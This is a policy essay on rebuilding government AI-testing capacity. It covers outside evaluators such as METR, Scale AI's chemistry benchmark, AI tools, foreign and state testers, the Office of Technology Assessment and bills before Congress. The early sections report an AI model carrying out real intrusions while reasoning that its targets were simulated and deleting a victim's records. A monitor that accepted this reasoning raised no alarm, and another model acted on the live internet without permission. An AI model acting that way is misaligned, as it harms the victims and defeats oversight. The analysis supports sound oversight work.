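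Anthropic also had no obvious need to confess, since its victims had not noticed and no federal rule required a report. The formula for hiding and penalties would have predicted silence. Once Anthropic had told Irregular, its contractor, the news could have leaked, but Google was in a similar position and waited. Some companies evidently disclose more than the threat of punishment can explain, and a regulator that treated all companies as adversaries might get less information from them.

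A cooperative company can still be wrong about its own product. Anthropic found the January intrusion only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, since Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, and now thinks that Claude was biased towards believing the targets were simulated, dismissed good evidence that they were real, and was reckless. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Claude had deleted records in one victim's system, which it had not mentioned in July.

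Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to investigate after the headlines had passed and for making these corrections. Until the corrections came weeks later, officials without their own testers had only the milder version. When Anthropic tried one of its newer automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor made the same mistake. It accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and raised no alarm.

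## Can outside evaluators, automation or other agencies make up for the loss?

A government that cannot test AI models itself can turn to a non-profit, a contractor, another agency or a foreign institute, or buy software that does part of the work. A good substitute needs access to the models and the skill to test them. It should be independent of the developer, free to publish its findings, and likely to last. It also needs some legal power, either its own or the government's, in case a developer refuses to cooperate.

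### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test AI models from outside both government and the developer. The best documented case is the work of METR, an American non-profit, on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not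 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be rechecked with each new model, and METR has had trouble finding the limits. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, which would have required more hard tasks. In September METR (2026) had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR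 did this work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Both evaluations concerned the ability to do AI research, which is only part of what a model would need to cause a catastrophe.

METR is most useful when it has evidence of its own. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

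Outside evaluators gained more access in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic also gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Three weeks later, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

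However, Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. The company's reason is fair, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence could mean several things. Officials who saw the evidence in confidence would still have to work out which interpretation was most likely.

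An invited evaluator also examines only the topics it has agreed to cover. METR's published reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that the most serious issue was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

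*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with such ties would often have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

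The objection about authority is correct, and METR's goodwill can't answer it. But outside evaluators can still make up for part of the loss. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. It also helped uncover an intrusion before it had read the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the transcripts of the fourth intrusion while assembling material for METR.

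METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected how it ran the study.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator learns a lot from talking to a company's employees, who know which questions to ask. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved such conversations.

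OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

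The public facts do not show who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have good reasons to forbid staff from sharing some things, such as customers' data or the design of an unreleased model. But the three also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say less, so written rules agreed with the evaluator beforehand would help.

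The law gives more protection to employees who talk to officials than to those who talk to private evaluators. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues responsible for dealing with the problem. These protected recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR. But a government office that receives such a report still needs someone who can understand it.

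### Scale AI's chemistry test

Contractors can supply tests that an agency lacks the staff to write. In February 2025 the American centre and the company Scale AI announced a joint research agreement. Its first product, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

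Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

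The division of labour was sensible, since the government chose chemistry and Scale had the people to build the test. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field and give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". He added that analysis and policy decisions should stay with officials.

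But Scale also sells data and testing to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company. This gives Scale a conflict of interest, because it holds questions that would be valuable to its customers and its largest shareholder, though nobody has shown that either relationship influenced DualChem.

Officials could guard against this by writing extra questions, keeping them from Scale, and checking whether any developer's models do suspiciously worse on them. They could also ask chemists with no connection to Scale to answer a sample of DualChem without seeing the official answers.

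Such checks can find honest mistakes too. Scale had earlier built a test called Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators did their own check and estimated about 18%. If 18% of a test's answers are wrong, a chemist who makes no mistakes will score about 82%, and a model could look less dangerous than it is. DualChem may be much more accurate, but only people who know chemistry can check its answers.

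The centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. Several small suppliers are easier to replace than one large one, but someone in government must specify each supplier's work and judge the result.

### Who pays the auditor and who picks it

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to address conflicts of interest in private audits. Developers that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee. It would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, pay them from the fees, and assign them to developers. A developer would still pay for its audit but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more business.

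An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that outside auditors' accuracy depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked. Certain factories there had to have their pollution measured by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

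Repeat measurements need public staff, or at least staff who answer to the public. In American accounting, firms still need a lot of checking after they are accredited. Since 2002 a public board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined, although it picks many audits because they are riskier.

An AI clearinghouse would need people to set standards, examine applicants, look for conflicts of interest and repeat a sample of the audits. It would have to hire them from the same small group of specialists that the testing centre hires from.

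The fee is also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could opt out. The public would at least know, and banks or government buyers could refuse to deal with that developer. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same political pressure, and it would control who audits whom.

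### Software instead of staff

AI tools can do some of the work of staff who have left. The FDA introduced one called Elsa across the agency in June 2025, two months after its second round of dismissals. Elsa helps employees read and write, and it can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code.

The evidence on time saved is thin. After a trial before the tool's launch, an official in the FDA's drug centre said that review tasks that used to take three days had taken him minutes. He was estimating his own gain on tasks that suited the tool. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates of this kind.

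In July 2025 CNN reported that Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Employees found it useful for meeting notes and emails, but one said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and the commissioner pointed out that its use was voluntary. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the complaints are weak evidence of how such a tool would perform today.

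The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had a worse experience with AI. In early 2025 the government's cost-cutting team used it to decide which of the department's contracts could be canceled. ProPublica found that the program read only the first few pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer who wrote it had no background in medicine or in the department's work. Staff who knew what the contracts were for could spot such errors, but the department gave some of them only hours to respond.

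When a tool makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files have a serious flaw, and a tool flags 18 of the flawed files along with 49 sound ones. Staff now read 67 files instead of 1,000, but the tool misses two flawed files. If an expert checks the tool by reading 100 of the 933 files it cleared, there is about an 80% chance that the expert finds neither. If the tool gets worse and misses ten, the same check still has about a one in three chance of finding none.

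A cheaper check is to add files with known flaws and count how many the tool catches. An expert has to invent flaws that resemble real ones, including kinds that are new to the tool. An agency can still run this check with fewer people reading routine files, but not if it dismisses those who could write the test cases.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can happen when a tool remains in use after its experienced users have left. A large piece of foam hit the wing during launch, and engineers at Boeing, NASA's contractor, used a program called Crater to estimate the damage. The accident investigators found that the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test Crater. Boeing had recently moved this analysis from California to Texas, and the engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before. Crater predicted serious damage, but the team discounted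 the result because the program usually overestimated. NASA's managers did not pursue the question further, and seven astronauts died during re-entry. More experienced analysts might have made the same mistake, but they would have been more likely to know how far outside its tested range the program was being used.

AI testing has a further difficulty, because the testing tool and the model being tested may come from the same company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment in Claude models. Such a review can catch errors in the argument, but if the models did have hidden aims, Claude's opinion would be among the least reliable evidence. A government tester that uses AI to read transcripts should therefore use models from more than one developer and have people read some of the transcripts.

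### Secret, foreign and state testers

Intelligence and weapons agencies know things that private evaluators are not allowed to know. The National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic on a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. METR could not have built it, because the most important facts about nuclear weapons are secret. Intelligence and weapons agencies also have large, steady budgets.

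The classified testing process that the president ordered in June 2026 is a poor replacement for a civilian centre. It covers only cyber skills, so it would not detect a model that gives bad medical advice or helps with a biological weapon. Because the results are secret, few outsiders can judge the quality of the testing. Members of Congress with access to classified information are an exception, but they have few technical staff of their own.

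Foreign institutes can fill part of the gap in public information. UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had acted without permission on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then attributed that incident and three of the company's own incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also listed changes the company had made. A British test thus helped change practice at an American developer without any American official taking part.

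But British ministers chose to give the British institute eight times the American centre's budget, and they will set its priorities by British needs. The institute also depends on American companies for access, and a future White House could ask those companies to stop providing it. Nor can every government rely on its allies for testing, because at least one of them has to do it.

Unlike the other substitutes, American states have some legal power. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services incident reports and regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets up a small office to oversee developers. Neither law requires companies to give the state a model to test. California's emergency office mostly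 deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it would need AI specialists to judge whether a summary had left something out. The states' powers may not last, since the Trump administration has set out to challenge state AI laws in court.

| Substitute | Access | Skill | Independence | Legal power | Publication | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Very good | High | Unpaid, but socially close | None | Conclusions, less of the evidence | While the company agrees |
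| Scale AI | Models it can use as a customer | High in writing tests | Sells to developers | None | Results, but not the questions | While the contract lasts |
| AI tools | Whatever the agency has | Uneven | Depends on the supplier | None | Up to the agency | Good, if experts maintain them |
| National Security Agency | Voluntary | High for cyber | From companies, not from the president | None over testing | Little or none | Good |
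| UK AISI | Voluntary | High | From companies and Washington | None | Good | Depends on British policy |
| California and New York | Reports, no models | Low so far | Good | Some | Limited | Open to legal challenge |

### How small can the office be?

The best argument for a small coordinating office is that these organizations have different weaknesses. The office could ask METR to look inside a company, pay Scale for test questions, get classified findings from the NSA and compare the results with Britain's. It would not need a hundred engineers, because the skilled people already work elsewhere, often for salaries that a government cannot match. It could replace a poor contractor far more easily than a poor department, and it could grow quickly when many models came out at once.

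NIST's encryption programme relies on private laboratories for testing, which shows that outside evaluation can work. European law goes further by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf, with the Commission's legal power.

But NIST's reviewers can check each product against a published standard, and no such standard exists for deciding whether a model is misaligned. An official who gets a reassuring report from METR, a worrying one from Britain and a secret one from the NSA has to work out why they differ. The reason might be a larger token budget, a different version of the model or a faulty test, and someone who has never run an evaluation is unlikely to be able to tell which.

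Outside evaluators also build on the American centre's published work, as the Office of Senator Budd pointed out. If the centre does less research, the groups that are supposed to replace it will have less to draw on.

A rough calculation suggests how many experts an office would need to judge what it buys or borrows. Suppose outsiders carry out 30 evaluations a year, each taking 1,000 hours, and the office repeats one in five. That is 6,000 hours, or four people working 1,500 hours each. Reading all 30 reports properly, at 100 hours apiece, takes two more. But those six people would have to cover network security, biology, chemistry, elicitation and statistics. Having two specialists in each field, so that a single resignation does not end the work, brings the total to ten, which means the office's minimum size depends more on the number of fields than on the number of models.

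At the $250,000 each assumed earlier, ten specialists cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the American centre's budget. The office can therefore be small, as supporters of a small office argue, but it cannot consist only of coordinators. If a cut removed the specialists and kept the managers, the office would be unable to judge its suppliers. The specialists also have to keep running tests themselves, because they would lose their skill if they only read other people's reports.

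The government's own testers would matter most when an arrangement with an outside evaluator broke down. If a developer ended METR's access after an unwelcome finding, the government could try to replace METR, but a new evaluator would need the same company's consent. With a legal right of access to the model and ten people who knew how to test it, officials could at least repeat the disputed part of the work.

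## How is lost capacity rebuilt, and how long does it take?

An agency can dismiss a probationary employee within days, but replacing that person takes months of recruitment, often a security check, and then training by colleagues who may also have left. These steps explain only part of the delay, because governments have sometimes built expert teams quickly once they decided to fund them.

### Replacing one evaluator

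AI testing is too new to have a record of how long it takes to replace staff, so the estimate below uses figures from other public jobs. By the Office of Personnel Management's count, the average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background checks, took about eight months to process a typical contractor's top-secret clearance in late 2024. Training an FDA device reviewer takes two to three years. The first recruits at the British institute were testing models within about a year, but many of them already knew the field.

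| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2 months (assumes a shortened procedure) | 3.5 months (federal average) |
| Clearance | None, or during training | 8 months (contractor average) |
| Training | 6 months (assumes an experienced recruit) | 24 months (the FDA's lower figure) |
| **Total** | **8 months** | **About 3 years** |

Training accounts for most of the difference, and its figure is the least certain. Clearance matters more than it used to, because replacing a tester takes longer as a government classifies more of its testing. A tester can examine a downloadable Chinese model without clearance, but needs it for the classified benchmarking that the president ordered in June 2026.

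When an agency replaces several people at once, it gets less done at first because experienced staff have to teach the recruits. Suppose an agency has ten evaluators, loses six and hires six recruits. If each recruit takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, the four who stayed lose the equivalent of one and a half people to teaching. Until the recruits become useful, the agency does the work of two and a half evaluators, down from four before the hiring. A manager who has to show results this year may therefore put off hiring or skip the teaching.

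Some measurements will still be missing after the team has recovered. BLS can never collect the prices of October 2025. AI testers are slightly better off, because they can test an old model again if someone has kept it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not give officials access to them. Human comparisons are harder to recover. To measure how much AI helps a novice with laboratory work, testers need a comparison group that works without AI, and people who have never relied on it get harder to find each year.

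### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1995 and has never brought it back. Congress had created the OTA in 1972 because members depended on the president's departments for advice about programmes those departments wanted money for. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint, during the House debate on creating the office, that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

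OTA collected evidence and consulted outside experts on a technology, then described the technology's likely effects and Congress's options without recommending one. The law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it resembles the people who interpret AI tests more than those who run them. It could demand information from any executive agency, and its board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, had subpoena power.

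The office grew quickly, from a reported 42 staff in 1974 to 151 in 1977. By March 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, and produced around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Other staff counts differ. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, a New York Times report from the same year, gives 130 professionals. Congress capped permanent employees at 143, so the higher totals probably include contractors. In about two decades the office produced some 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

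Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment had a case, and some of them were Democrats. As early as 1979, Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of its budget, said colleagues kept telling him that it duplicated the work of Congress's other research agencies. Duplication was still the main complaint in 1995. Critics also found the reports slow, expensive, sometimes biased, and useful mainly to a small group of members. The complaint about speed is hard to dismiss, because a careful study is of little use to a committee that has already voted. Delay matters even more for AI, because a report that comes out a year late can describe models that nobody uses any more.

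The Republican majority elected in 1994 wanted a smaller government and started with Congress's own agencies, including the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million to pay for them. In the Senate, an attempt to save the office failed by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, six months after the first firm reports of the plan. In *In Memoriam*, Houghton (1995), a Republican, thanked its staff on behalf of the House.

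Congress still had the Congressional Research Service, the auditors at GAO and the National Academies. It lost a permanent staff who worked only for Congress and spent months at a time on a single technical question. Princeton University has kept the staff's reports online, but no staff remain to update them.

The law that created OTA is also still in force, so reviving the office takes only money and appointments to its board. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment to give it $2.5 million. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, less than a fifth of the office's last full budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final budget left the money out.

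GAO is a large part of the reason. Congress began asking it for technology assessments in 2002, and by 2019 it had produced 16. OTA had produced 750, although many of those were shorter documents. In 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, enough to replace OTA at about its old size. The team had more than 100 staff within a few years.

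The partial replacement then weakened the case for reviving OTA. Congress commissioned a study of its needs from the National Academy of Public Administration in 2018, but the academy did not evaluate that option because GAO was already building up its own team. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and adding a small science adviser's office.

GAO's team does some of what OTA did, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing the use of AI in government. But it belongs to an auditing agency that serves all of Congress on every subject, and it has no bipartisan board of members of Congress to defend it. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, though the final law kept it roughly level.

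OTA's early growth weakens any claim that expertise takes decades to rebuild. The office more than tripled its staff in three years, and the British AI institute went from one researcher to more than thirty in less than a year. A government that wants an expert body can have a working one in about two years. After 1995, the obstacle in Congress was the lack of a majority willing to fund one.

### Getting AI specialists into government

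There are few candidates. Frazier puts the number of AI doctorates awarded in 2022 at 205. Many good evaluators have no doctorate, but agencies now face more competition for them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will want to hire the same people.

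Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting experts. The ordinary American civil-service scale ends just below $200,000, while in 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs with salaries above $300,000, excluding shares. Special pay scales can narrow the gap. Under the House bill on the testing centre, discussed below, a few experts could earn as much as the vice-president, roughly $290,000. But the British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff on salaries of up to about £145,000, so a government does not have to match the laboratories' pay. It can attract staff with work on unreleased models from several developers, which no single company can offer.

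Since December 2023, the Office of Personnel Management has let agencies save time by hiring directly for certain AI posts, without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. This shortens only the step in the first row of the timeline, and managers still need someone who can tell a skilled evaluator from an applicant who only talks well about the work.

Fixed-term posts appeal to people who would not choose a career in government. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The US Digital Service had brought in technologists for short terms since 2014, but that route closed in January 2025, when the administration turned the service into its cost-cutting team.

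Whether a two-year post is long enough depends on how long training takes. A recruit who needs six months to become fully useful gives the agency eighteen months of full work, but one who needs two years leaves just as training ends. Fixed terms therefore suit experienced recruits much better than graduates, and they work only if some permanent staff stay to teach each new group.

Secondment, in which an employer lends an employee, is the fastest way to obtain current skills, because engineers at frontier laboratories know the latest models. It also creates the worst conflicts of interest. Federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of an employer they have arranged to join. An engineer who holds shares in one developer should not test that developer's models, and arguably should not test its competitors' models either, since a bad result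 for one company helps the others. That may leave the engineer little to do except write test methods. Another conflict arises when an engineer returns to their employer after seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

A government can reduce these risks by making recruits sell their shares or by delaying their return to the industry, but both make the offer less attractive. Organisations that don't build frontier models are a better source of staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can already borrow people from universities, state governments and many non-profits, usually for up to two years. The House bill would also let the centre exchange staff with similar institutes abroad. The British institute's staff have the right skills and no shares at stake, though Britain has few to spare.

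### Four proposals in Congress

Four proposals in Congress would give AI testing a firmer legal basis, but none is law as of 4 December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Money and staff | Who tests, and with what access | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year; up to 15 experts on special pay | The centre, if the developer agrees | House committee approved it in June |
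| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary; no sum in the sponsors' summary | Licensed private verifiers, with unredacted records | July version went to two committees; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | No figure in early coverage | Private verifiers, before the government approves a release | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | No figure in early coverage | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

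The AI Security and Innovation Act, as set out in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would write the American centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test models under voluntary agreements and have no regulatory power. Federal and state governments could not regulate an activity using what a company had told the centre about it. The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, so the bill would not end the secrecy of 2026.

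The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing the cap on experts. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

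The centre already does similar work and could carry out most of these duties now, but it would have little capacity for each. They include testing American and foreign models, improving security, helping to write standards and checking whether companies adopt them. The bill's three-month deadline for finding a director might be the first to be missed, since the centre's present vacancy had already lasted longer than that by November.

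The bill would also give the centre limited security. It authorises $20 million, but a separate budget law would have to provide the money each year. OTA has had an authorising law but no budget since 1996. Even if Congress funded the new centre, its legal basis would expire after five years.

**The FRONTIER Act** would rely on private testers. The July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A developer that defied the suspension could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. One that broke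 the reporting and verification duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who led the original with her.

The government's part is to license the verifiers, which takes expertise. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the new under secretary to find that "every element" of an applicant's testing plan is adequate, and to revoke a licence if technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. It would allow 180 days to write the rules for this and two other sets. A public comment period as long as the 90 days NIST gave for its latest draft guidance would use up half that time, and the under secretary's office would start with no staff. It could borrow staff from the centre, which would then do less testing.

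**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes further. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would also do the testing under this bill.

The workload may be manageable. The ten specialists who could check 30 outside evaluations a year could also review the verifiers' reports on two dozen models. But releases come in bursts, and developers would lose sales each week their models waited for review. An office without spare capacity would be under pressure to approve models it had barely looked at.

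The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the best access. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking expert advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The later discussion draft would place the evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model, and the centre could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew.

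The present centre could not staff this. METR needed six people for its work inside Anthropic. Putting six people at each of six developers would take 36, who at $250,000 each would cost $9 million, almost the centre's whole budget. Nobody would be left to study Chinese models or write new tests. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may also adopt its views, so the government would need extra people to rotate them.

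Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. That is a long time in a field that changes monthly, but an agency would need about that long to recruit and train evaluators, so an earlier start could leave inspections to people who aren't yet qualified to do them. Congress could shorten the wait by providing the money and hiring powers immediately and letting the companies' duties begin as staff arrived. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, and the secretary would need good evidence to use it from the first day.

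### Cheaper ways to keep capacity

Preventing a loss takes much less work than repairing it. The easiest precaution is to write down and archive test methods, including the code, the transcripts and what each task was meant to measure. Doing this as part of the job may take an evaluator a few days per test. An archive lets a successor repeat an old test, but OTA's reports show that it goes out of date without staff.

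An office preserves more when leavers overlap with their successors. Suppose an office of 40 loses eight people a year and pays each successor to start three months early. At $250,000 a year per employee, that costs $500,000, or 5% of a $10 million budget. But the office has to recruit before it knows who will leave, because federal hiring takes about three months and employees often give two weeks' notice. It could keep two or three trainees in the fields where it has only one expert. A little-used federal scheme also lets staff close to retirement work half-time while drawing part of their pension, provided they spend some of that time mentoring. None of these measures helps when a buyout sets one departure date for everybody.

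Minimum staffing rules protect against sudden cuts, but they are easy to design badly. If a rule sets only the total number of employees, managers can keep administrators and lose biologists. If it requires only the output, as the law does for the Agriculture Department's crop forecasts, the agency can publish less thorough reports. A better rule would require two qualified people for each essential test or data series. Supporters of cuts can fairly object that such rules preserve work that is no longer useful, so each rule should expire unless Congress renews it. Congress has more often set maximums, such as OTA's limit of 143 employees, and the House bill would set a limit of 15 experts.

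Agencies can publish measures of their own capacity at almost no cost, and these would show a decline before it caused harm. The American Statistical Association, an outside group, already publishes such measures for the 13 statistical agencies. Its mid-2026 update, which Crosby and Pierson summarise, tracks staff, permanent leaders and purchasing power. Volunteers also help it monitor changes in what the agencies publish. No comparable outside group reports on the AI testing centre, and even the size of the centre's staff is hard to establish.

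The House bill would require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and staffing gaps. The report should give the number of evaluators in each field and how many have more than two years' experience, since staff numbers at the relocated Agriculture Department agencies recovered long before experience levels did. It should also compare the number of leading models released with the number tested, and list how many days each test took. Officials may not want developers or foreign governments to know which tests they can't run, so they could send those details to Congress in confidence and publish the totals.
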